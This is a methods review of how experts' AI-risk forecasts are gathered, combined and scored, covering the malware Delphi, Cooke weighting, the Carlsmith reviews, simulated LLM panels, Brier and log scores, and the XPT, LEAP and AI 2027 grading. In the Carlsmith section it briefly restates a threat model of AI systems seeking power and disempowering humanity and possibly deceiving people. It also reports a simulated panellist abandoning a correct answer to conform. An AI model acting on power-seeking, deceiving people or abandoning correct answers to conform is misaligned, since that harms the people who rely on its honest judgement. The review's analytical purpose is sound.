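The workshop lasted two hours, online. The researchers split the experts into two groups, because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion. Each task got 15 minutes: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. These were the final estimates:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
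|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The average for the last row is 58%, but nobody gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

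Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than puzzles and that few people know how to use a model well. Testing models on more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which measure the real task more directly.

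The panel was also small. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and nine attended. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question. The figures for the three hardest tasks therefore come from five people.

Another problem is that only the first estimates for the first task were fully independent, because each group had talked before starting the second. Before any discussion, six of the seven experts in the published data answered between 25% and 35%. The seventh answered 75% and later lowered it to 30%. On the last task, the first estimates were already 65–75% in one group and 37–38% in the other. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. The groups may have disagreed all along about what hard puzzles show, or discussion may have led each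 group to a shared view. Collecting private answers to all five tasks before any discussion would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The tasks also came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Shuffling them would avoid that. Others asked how good the target's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task once or every time. Murray and colleagues later published a six-step method in which they defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten, asked for ranges, spread the rounds over a longer period, and brought in superforecasters to question the experts' reasons. The method takes experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model.

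### Cooke's classical model

Some experts are better at this than others. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to find out which. Alongside the real questions, experts answer a set of test questions, perhaps ten, whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each quantity they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer falls below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, and so on, which gives $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. The organiser counts the shares $s = (s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$ that actually fell in each band and calculates

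$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad C = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of test questions and $\chi^2_3$ a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. A second score, $K$, measures informativeness, which is how much the expert's ranges narrow things down compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. Expert $e$ then gets the weight

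$$w_e = \begin{cases} C_e K_e & \text{if } C_e \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

divided by the sum of everyone's weights. The organiser usually sets the cut-off $\alpha$ at the value that makes the combined panel score best on the test questions.

Suppose Anna's ranges contain eight of ten true answers, four in each middle band, with one miss on each side. Her $C$ is 0.83. Ben's ranges are much narrower, so his $K$ is 2 compared with her 1, but they contain only four true answers, two in each middle band, with three misses on each side. His $C$ is 0.0018. Anna's weight is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.0036. Ben gets only 0.4% of the total weight because his narrower ranges don't make up for his poor calibration.

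The scores are sensitive to luck when there are few questions. If Anna had missed one more answer on each side, her $C$ would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.10.

The main evidence for the model comes from studies that calculate experts' weights from some of the test questions and check them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 professional studies and found that weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26. Robert Clemen (2008), who left out one question at a time in 14 studies, found no clear advantage. Defenders call his check unfair because leaving out a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight just when it would have helped. These checks cover only test questions, and nobody can confirm that the weights improve answers to the questions that have no known answer. The weights also sometimes make little difference. In a 2019 study of ice sheets and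 sea-level rise, which Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed, the weighted and unweighted medians for 2050 under high warming were about the same.

Test questions are hard to find for AI. A good one has an answer that the organiser knows and the experts don't, and it requires the same knowledge as the real question. Unpublished results would work for some purposes, such as benchmark scores or the share of novices who finish a task in a trial. But companies hold most unpublished results, and experts hear about published ones within days. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well may also know little about how criminals behave, and there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. The sensible course is to apply the weights only to the parts of a risk model that resemble the test questions, and to publish the equally weighted result alongside the weighted one.

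### Five estimates and three averages

Most panels have no test scores, so the organiser has to combine the answers some other way. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 40%. The mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%. The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability $p_i$ to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts back:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.0147, \qquad \frac{0.0147}{1.0147} \approx 1.5\%.$$

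If each bad outcome costs £1 billion, the expected loss is £87 million, £10 million or £15 million, from the same five people. Changing one answer at a time shows what drives each result:

| | As given | 40% becomes 80% | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Readers can't tell from the mean that four of the five experts think the risk is 2% or less, because one person's answer accounts for 8 of the 8.7 percentage points. The median doesn't reveal the dissenter at all, and would be the same if that person were certain of disaster. Readers also can't tell from the geometric mean how much it depends on very low answers. If one expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it falls by about three-quarters, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

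If you think one of the five estimates is right and have no idea which, the laws of probability give you the ordinary mean. The argument for the geometric mean is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it doubles the combined odds too, which doesn't happen with the ordinary mean. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that used a geometric mean to reach a headline risk of about 1.6%, drew the objection that this is the wrong way to combine probabilities across different possible worlds. The objection is strong when the experts are describing rival theories of how the world works, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 40% makes the overall risk at least 8%, however small the other estimates are.

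The median is a fair summary of what a typical panellist thinks, and it limits the effect of a panellist who has misread the question. But it is better to ask that panellist how they understood it. In the malware study, conversations after the workshop revealed two misreadings that no formula could have identified.

Whatever average a review uses, it should publish all five experts' estimates with the reasons for each, because a reader who sees only "1%" can't tell whether the experts agreed or one of them gave a serious warning. The dissenter should write their own paragraph, including what evidence would change their mind, because an organiser's summary tends to leave out the part of the argument that the majority didn't understand.

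### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report that estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on those before it, and got about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and published twelve of the reviews. Separately, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) summarises those reviews.

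| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Published reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic situation becomes feasible | 65% | 80% | 10% to over 99% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20–90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1–80% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10–95% |
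| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | under 1% to 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | under 0.1% to 98% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** | **0.00002% to over 77%** |

The ranges for single premises leave out Nate Soares, who grouped several premises together, and the lowest answer on the last premise may be a misreading. The twelve reviewers' overall probabilities vary too widely for any single number to represent them. Their mean is about 17%, their median is just under 3%, and their geometric mean of odds is about 1.3%, counting "over 77%" as 77% and "under 0.001%" as 0.001%.

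Publishing the probability each reviewer gave each premise reveals disagreements that the totals hide. David Wallace and an anonymous engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but Wallace gave 10% to the first premise and 95% to the fourth, while the engineer gave 90% and 10%. The arrival of advanced AI would raise Wallace's estimate a lot and the engineer's very little.

The written arguments are just as useful. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner put the risk at 0.5%, largely because he expected many competing AI systems, companies and states to keep any dangerous system in check. Carlsmith replied in the margin that no single system has to win, because humans as a whole could lose power to AI systems that still compete with one another, much as chimpanzees lost out to humans who were competing among themselves. He thought the disagreement was about whether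 people, with the tools they can control, would stay competitive. Aschenbrenner also said that his mind could be changed by research on whether many systems might deceive people in the same way and whether one might improve very suddenly. By contrast, Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* accepts that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure "much too low".

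The elicitation was loosely structured. The reviewers had read Carlsmith's own numbers before giving theirs, the instructions asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims", and the twelve reviewers had no organised discussion or second round. The superforecasters followed a stricter procedure. They answered independently, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and updated their answers a final time in May 2023.

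Their answers also show why combining answers separately at each step can mislead. Multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2%, but the median of their overall answers was 1%. Someone who gives a high probability to one premise often gives high probabilities to others, and this link is lost when the organiser takes a median at each step. Even one person's answers can differ in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the AI 2027 forecasters, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall answer was 65%. Murray and colleagues keep the links between an expert's answers in their risk models by drawing all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert.

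The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a value judgment. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to forecasters on it. He could have left it out of the forecast and asked about it separately.

The reviews showed clearly where people disagreed but did very little to narrow the disagreement. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. Their arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far their records on short-term questions carried over to 2070, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers. He also conceded that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. By then he had already raised his own estimate. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, records that he put it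 at more than 10% a year after the draft, although most of the published reviewers gave estimates below 5%.

Carlsmith also made small edits to the forecasts. One superforecaster gave two forecasts under two definitions of a term, and Carlsmith averaged them after discussion with Good Judgment. He replaced several "0.01%" answers from another superforecaster because they didn't match that person's written review. Both changes are acceptable because he disclosed them, but it would have been better for someone other than the author under review to make them.

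### Panels of simulated experts

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz tested a Delphi in which language models fill every role. Five copies of one model each receive a professional profile, such as malware analyst or threat-intelligence analyst, and another acts as facilitator. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, repeating the malware study took five minutes and cost $1.69.

The true chance that a criminal group succeeds is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels indirectly. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores, in a single round without feedback. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors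 of 12 to 20 points. The estimates became much less accurate when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, as expected if the panels had been using relevant information. The models did far worse when asked to recall scores from one of the benchmarks, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of their accuracy.

These hidden scores work like Cooke's test questions and have the same weakness. Estimating an agent's score from its rivals' scores is a very different task from estimating what criminals will do with that agent.

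Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with three human ones. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. In a later ransomware study, the simulated panels stayed close to the human medians for most probabilities but not for counts. Given a baseline of 10 criminal groups, the median estimate for the most capable AI was 30 from the human panel, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1. For sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human median.

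Agreement between models and humans doesn't show that either is right. A panel close to Group A is far from Group B, but that doesn't show which group understood criminals better. The humans and models also started from the same baselines and read the same task descriptions, and they agreed most when the answer was near a baseline. The models learned from writing by people in the experts' professions, so they may have picked up the same mistakes.

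In the ransomware study, the panellists' answers depended more on the underlying model than on the assigned profile, so five profiles are not equivalent to five experts. Changing the profile moved first-round answers by 2.4 points on average, while changing the model moved them by 4.8. After the facilitator's summary, the difference between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The panel's final agreement is therefore a poor guide to its uncertainty. In the benchmark tests, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39–80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between models instead.

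Simulated panels look most useful for rehearsing an expert review. One ransomware question stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. Four of the five panellists in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, although the question was meant to ask about the average among victims who pay. With clearer wording, every panellist started near $550,000. An organiser could find such a fault in an afternoon, before asking experts for a month of their time.

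### Signs that a panel has gone wrong

*Anchoring* makes experts' answers cluster close to a number the organiser supplied. In the malware study, where the baseline was 25%, experts gave first estimates of 25%, 25.1% and 25.5%. They may have thought AI made almost no difference, but they might also have given quite different numbers without the baseline. Withholding the baseline from half the panel until they have given their first answers would show how much it affects the estimates.

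*Deference* is harder to see because people seldom admit to it. In the ransomware study, the human experts' answers moved closer together between rounds, yet fewer than 1% of their written reasons mentioned the panel's average or feedback. Deference was clearer in the simulated panels, where one Claude Opus 4.1 panellist read the ransom question correctly and answered $575,000, while the rest of the panel was wrong. When told that one expert was well above the rest, it cut its answer to $275,000 and gave being an outlier as the reason. A reviewer should therefore compare each person's first and second answers and look for a new argument or fact behind each large move.

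A structured review can also fail because participants hardly discuss the questions. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe how the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took 169 forecasters through four stages over four months. But one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, wrote that in their subgroup "barely any arguing happened". A reviewer would learn more from the number of messages per question than from a diagram of the stages.

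When a panel's members all come from one school of thought, they tend to give similar numbers for the same reasons and cite the same few papers, and the narrow spread of their estimates looks like certainty. The organiser can ask each member to name a competent person who would disagree, then invite some of those people.

*Dropout* can make a panel appear to reach consensus when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose six of ten experts say 2% and four say 20%. If three of the four leave, the mean falls from 9.2% to 4.6% and the panel looks nearly unanimous. Reviewers can check for this by comparing the earlier answers of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed. In the malware study, the two people whose answers stop halfway had been close to their own groups' averages, so their departure probably didn't cause the split. The MIT Delphi study lost 58 of its 272 experts before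 the end, so the same comparison would be worth making there.

Finally, experts may *depend on the field they are judging*. Murphy and Matthews point out that teams building AI systems have strong incentives to call their risks manageable, because a high rating can delay a launch or require spending on safeguards. Researchers whose grants depend on fear of AI have the opposite incentive. Excluding both groups would remove much of the available knowledge, so the organiser should record each member's employer and funders, and publish separate estimates for members with a stake in a high rating, members with a stake in a low rating, and members with no stake in either.

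## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes are known

When experts disagree, a reviewer can check how well each has forecast in the past. Many AI forecasts from recent years can now be checked against what happened, so some forecasters have a track record. A scoring rule converts each forecast probability and its outcome into a number, and the reviewer averages those numbers over many questions.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

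In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

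Let $p$ be the forecast probability, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scores are

$$\text{Brier} = (p-o)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the event happens} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Lower is better for both. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

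| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score if AI had not reached gold | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score if AI had not reached gold | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes $q$ but reports $p$, her expected Brier score is

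$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p = q$. Her expected logarithmic score, $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, is also lowest when $p = q$.

Some scoring rules look fair but are not proper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and forecasts a probability of $p$ expects a score of $0.1 + 0.8p$, which is lowest at $p = 0$. A reviewer who used this rule would encourage forecasters to call every unlikely catastrophe impossible.

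### Which rule to use for rare risks

The superforecasters' Brier score on the Olympiad question is 14% higher than the experts', while their logarithmic score is 54% higher. The difference between the logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts' probability was almost four times the superforecasters'.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters more as probabilities get smaller. Suppose the right probability of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Her expected Brier score rises by 0.00008, the same as if she had said 49.1% when the right answer was 50%. The first error raises her expected logarithmic score nearly 90 times as much as the second. Understating the probability of a catastrophe tenfold could easily change a regulator's decision, while being off by 0.9 percentage points near 50% almost never would, so the logarithmic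 score is the better choice for rare risks.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% for an event that happens gets an infinitely bad overall score, however good her other answers were and even if the zero was a typing error. To prevent this, the organiser can announce a floor beforehand, such as 0.01%, and treat anything lower as 0.01%. The organiser should tell readers of the scores that the floor removes any difference between forecasts below it.

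Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score quickly distinguishes between forecasters who give different small probabilities. If one forecaster says 0.1% on every question and another says 1%, the first scores very slightly better each time the event doesn't happen. When an event does happen, the first forecaster loses as much ground to the second as she gained over about 180 uneventful questions under the Brier score, or about 250 under the logarithmic score.

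### Calibration and telling events from non-events

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. The other skill is *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) calls it resolution, another common name. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 possible incidents, of which ten occur.

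| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10% for all 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.090 |
| Dev | 40% for 20 incidents, 2.5% for the other 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | 0.068 |
| Ella | 70% for the same 20, 2.5% for the other 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | 0.086 |

Carla's calibration is perfect, but her forecasts give no clue about which incidents to prepare for. Dev is equally well calibrated and also picks out the dangerous ones. Ella sorts the incidents as well as Dev does but exaggerates the risk of the 20. To see the two skills separately, the reviewer groups forecasts by their stated probability and splits the Brier score into three parts:

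$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - f_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2 \;+\; \bar f(1-\bar f).$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts gave the probability $p_k$, a share $f_k$ of those events happened, and $\bar f$ is the share of all events that happened. The first sum measures calibration error, which is zero for Carla and Dev and 0.018 for Ella. The second sum measures discrimination, which is zero for Carla and 0.0225 for Dev and Ella.

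A company could use Ella's forecasts to decide which incidents to look at first, but a regulator that acts on anything above 50% would act on 20 incidents too many. If her exaggeration is consistent, a reviewer can correct it by reading her 70% as 40%, though this kind of correction wouldn't help Carla.

The last term, $\bar f(1-\bar f)$, depends only on how often the events happen, so Brier scores from different question sets aren't comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. On another question set where 5% of the events happen, a person who forecasts 5% every time will score 0.048 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

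For quantities such as revenue or benchmark scores, reviewers can check calibration by counting how many stated ranges contain the true value. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Respondents could give ranges they were 80% sure of. The share that contained the true value varied from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for a coding benchmark, and averaged 77% over seven questions. This average is close to 80%, but everyone who answered a given question was predicting the same number, so the 906 ranges provide only seven separate tests of calibration.

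### A scoring procedure

Reviewers make many small choices when they score a forecaster's record, and any of them can make the forecaster look better or worse than they are. Reviewers should therefore write these choices down before looking at the outcomes.

1. Fix the question set. List every question whose deadline has passed, including those that resolved "no". Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to each of 40 incidents and four happened, as they should have. Her Brier score is 0.09. If the reviewer collects only the four that made the news, it is 0.81.
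2. Fix which forecast counts. Later forecasts are easier. The 2025 survey asked about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. The median forecast from before the announcement ended up about 30% too low, and the median from after it about 10% too high.
3. Decide how to treat void and missing answers. ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 50%, as *The copier line* (2026) explains, so nobody gains by skipping hard questions. With rare risks, 50% is a harsh penalty, and it may be fairer to compare people only on questions they all answered.
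4. Score some simple baselines on the same questions, such as "nothing changes", "the recent trend continues" and "events happen as often as they used to". A forecaster who can't beat these has added little.
5. Report the uncertainty. *The copier line* draws questions at random from each forecaster's record, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. Doing this 2,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the average scores gives an interval. If several questions depend on one event, the reviewer should draw them as a group.

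Even a well-run comparison proves little when it covers few questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 20 independent events, and 10% is right every time. The chance that none of them happens is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so a critic who points out that none happened has shown very little. If the right probability had been 3%, the chance of no events would have been 54%, so the record favours 3% over 10% by a factor of only about 4.5. It would take 29 forecasts of 10% without an event before the chance of that result fell below 5%, and 299 forecasts of 1%.

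Reviewers need even more questions to compare two skilled forecasters. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,417 questions about past events, which AI systems answer using only a fixed collection of documents. That many questions are enough to detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score. Precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, so 38 questions of the same kind would be enough to detect only differences of at least about 0.024. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench is smaller than that.

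### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts to debate the questions and revise their forecasts again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. All forecasts were final as of 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

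By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute scored them in a report released in September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did:

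| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

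If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But faster progress in language models would have raised all four results together, so the misses are closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI than to four separate ones, and these odds exaggerate how surprising the results were.

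Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. A reviewer who looked only at the AI questions might wrongly conclude that experts are generally the better forecasters.

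Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This result should make reviewers wary of paying for elaborate forecasts of slow trends. It doesn't make "no change" a safe assumption for a risk register, because a method can do well on average and still fail on the few questions where something important changes. For example, anyone who assumed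 no change in 2022 would have expected no AI gold medal.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but not that it beat the trend. To see why combining forecasts helps, consider two people who give 10% and 50% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49. Under either scoring rule, the average forecast can't score worse than its contributors do on average. This isn't guaranteed for medians, but they usually help too, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Combining forecasts doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the one about AI's speed.

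The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a reviewer can't use this tournament to dismiss either forecasters who are worried about catastrophe or those who aren't. However, the analysis could have missed a modest link, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and noise in a measurement pushes correlations towards zero.

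The questions that resolve first aren't a representative sample of the whole set. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding fault with a test on which AI systems do well, but the same problem affects the tournament. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

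### The LEAP panel's near-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. In late 2025 it asked what the best AI score would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

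A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look less dramatic. The hard section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, a score of five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Because the question was about the best score of any model, one lucky run is enough to raise the answer. The experts still guessed too low, but the size of their error is uncertain.

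LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked people to predict METR's time horizon at 80% reliability for the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Before the survey closed, then, METR's figure had already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was close to the other two. Anyone who scores this question will need the date of each answer, because people who replied in the last three days could have seen METR's new figure.

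The results on these two questions agree with the tournament's, but both questions concern software benchmarks, and the institute chose to highlight them. To judge the panel fairly, a reviewer would have to score every LEAP question that has come due.

Some LEAP answers can't go into such a score because they predict a share of votes rather than the probability of a scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* points out that one question asks what percentage of panellists will choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. Someone who expects 30% to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that.

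### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

titotal criticised the timelines model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario also made predictions about 2025, but they can't be given a Brier score because it is one detailed story without probabilities. Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing.

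The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the forecasters' own scenario by the *pace of progress*. A pace of 50% means that progress the scenario expected in six months took twelve. Up to the end of 2025, quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasters published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results with the paper, and later put the pace at about 75%.

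The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, a rise about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, but the scenario had predicted this for June.

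The headline figure depends on how the forecasters combined these results. They averaged within categories first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The forecasters say they averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. That is a fair reason, and they disclosed the alternative, but a plain average chosen in advance would also have been defensible.

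A forecast's score can also depend on which version the reviewer grades. METR's coding time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, so by that measure the model was accurate. But it grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they originally showed the public, which contained an error, so that curve was about 50% too fast. A reviewer should report both comparisons.

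A prediction can also miss because its starting point was wrong. The forecasters gave themselves a grade of only 17% on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. On the blog Second Thoughts, an outside reader took the grade to mean that the speed-up was 17% of the forecast, and one of the forecasters explained that it described the pace of progress. Grades should appear with their formulas, since even a careful reader can misunderstand them in this way.

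The scenario's qualitative predictions were graded even more loosely. The forecasters judged most of them to be on pace, using phrases such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate". They admitted that one was easy because it was already true when they published. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now put the lead at no more than two months. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post gave a B or B-minus to their claim that companies would update models "frequently", which the reader took to mean daily or weekly retraining. One of the forecasters replied that the scenario doesn't predict retraining that often until early 2027.

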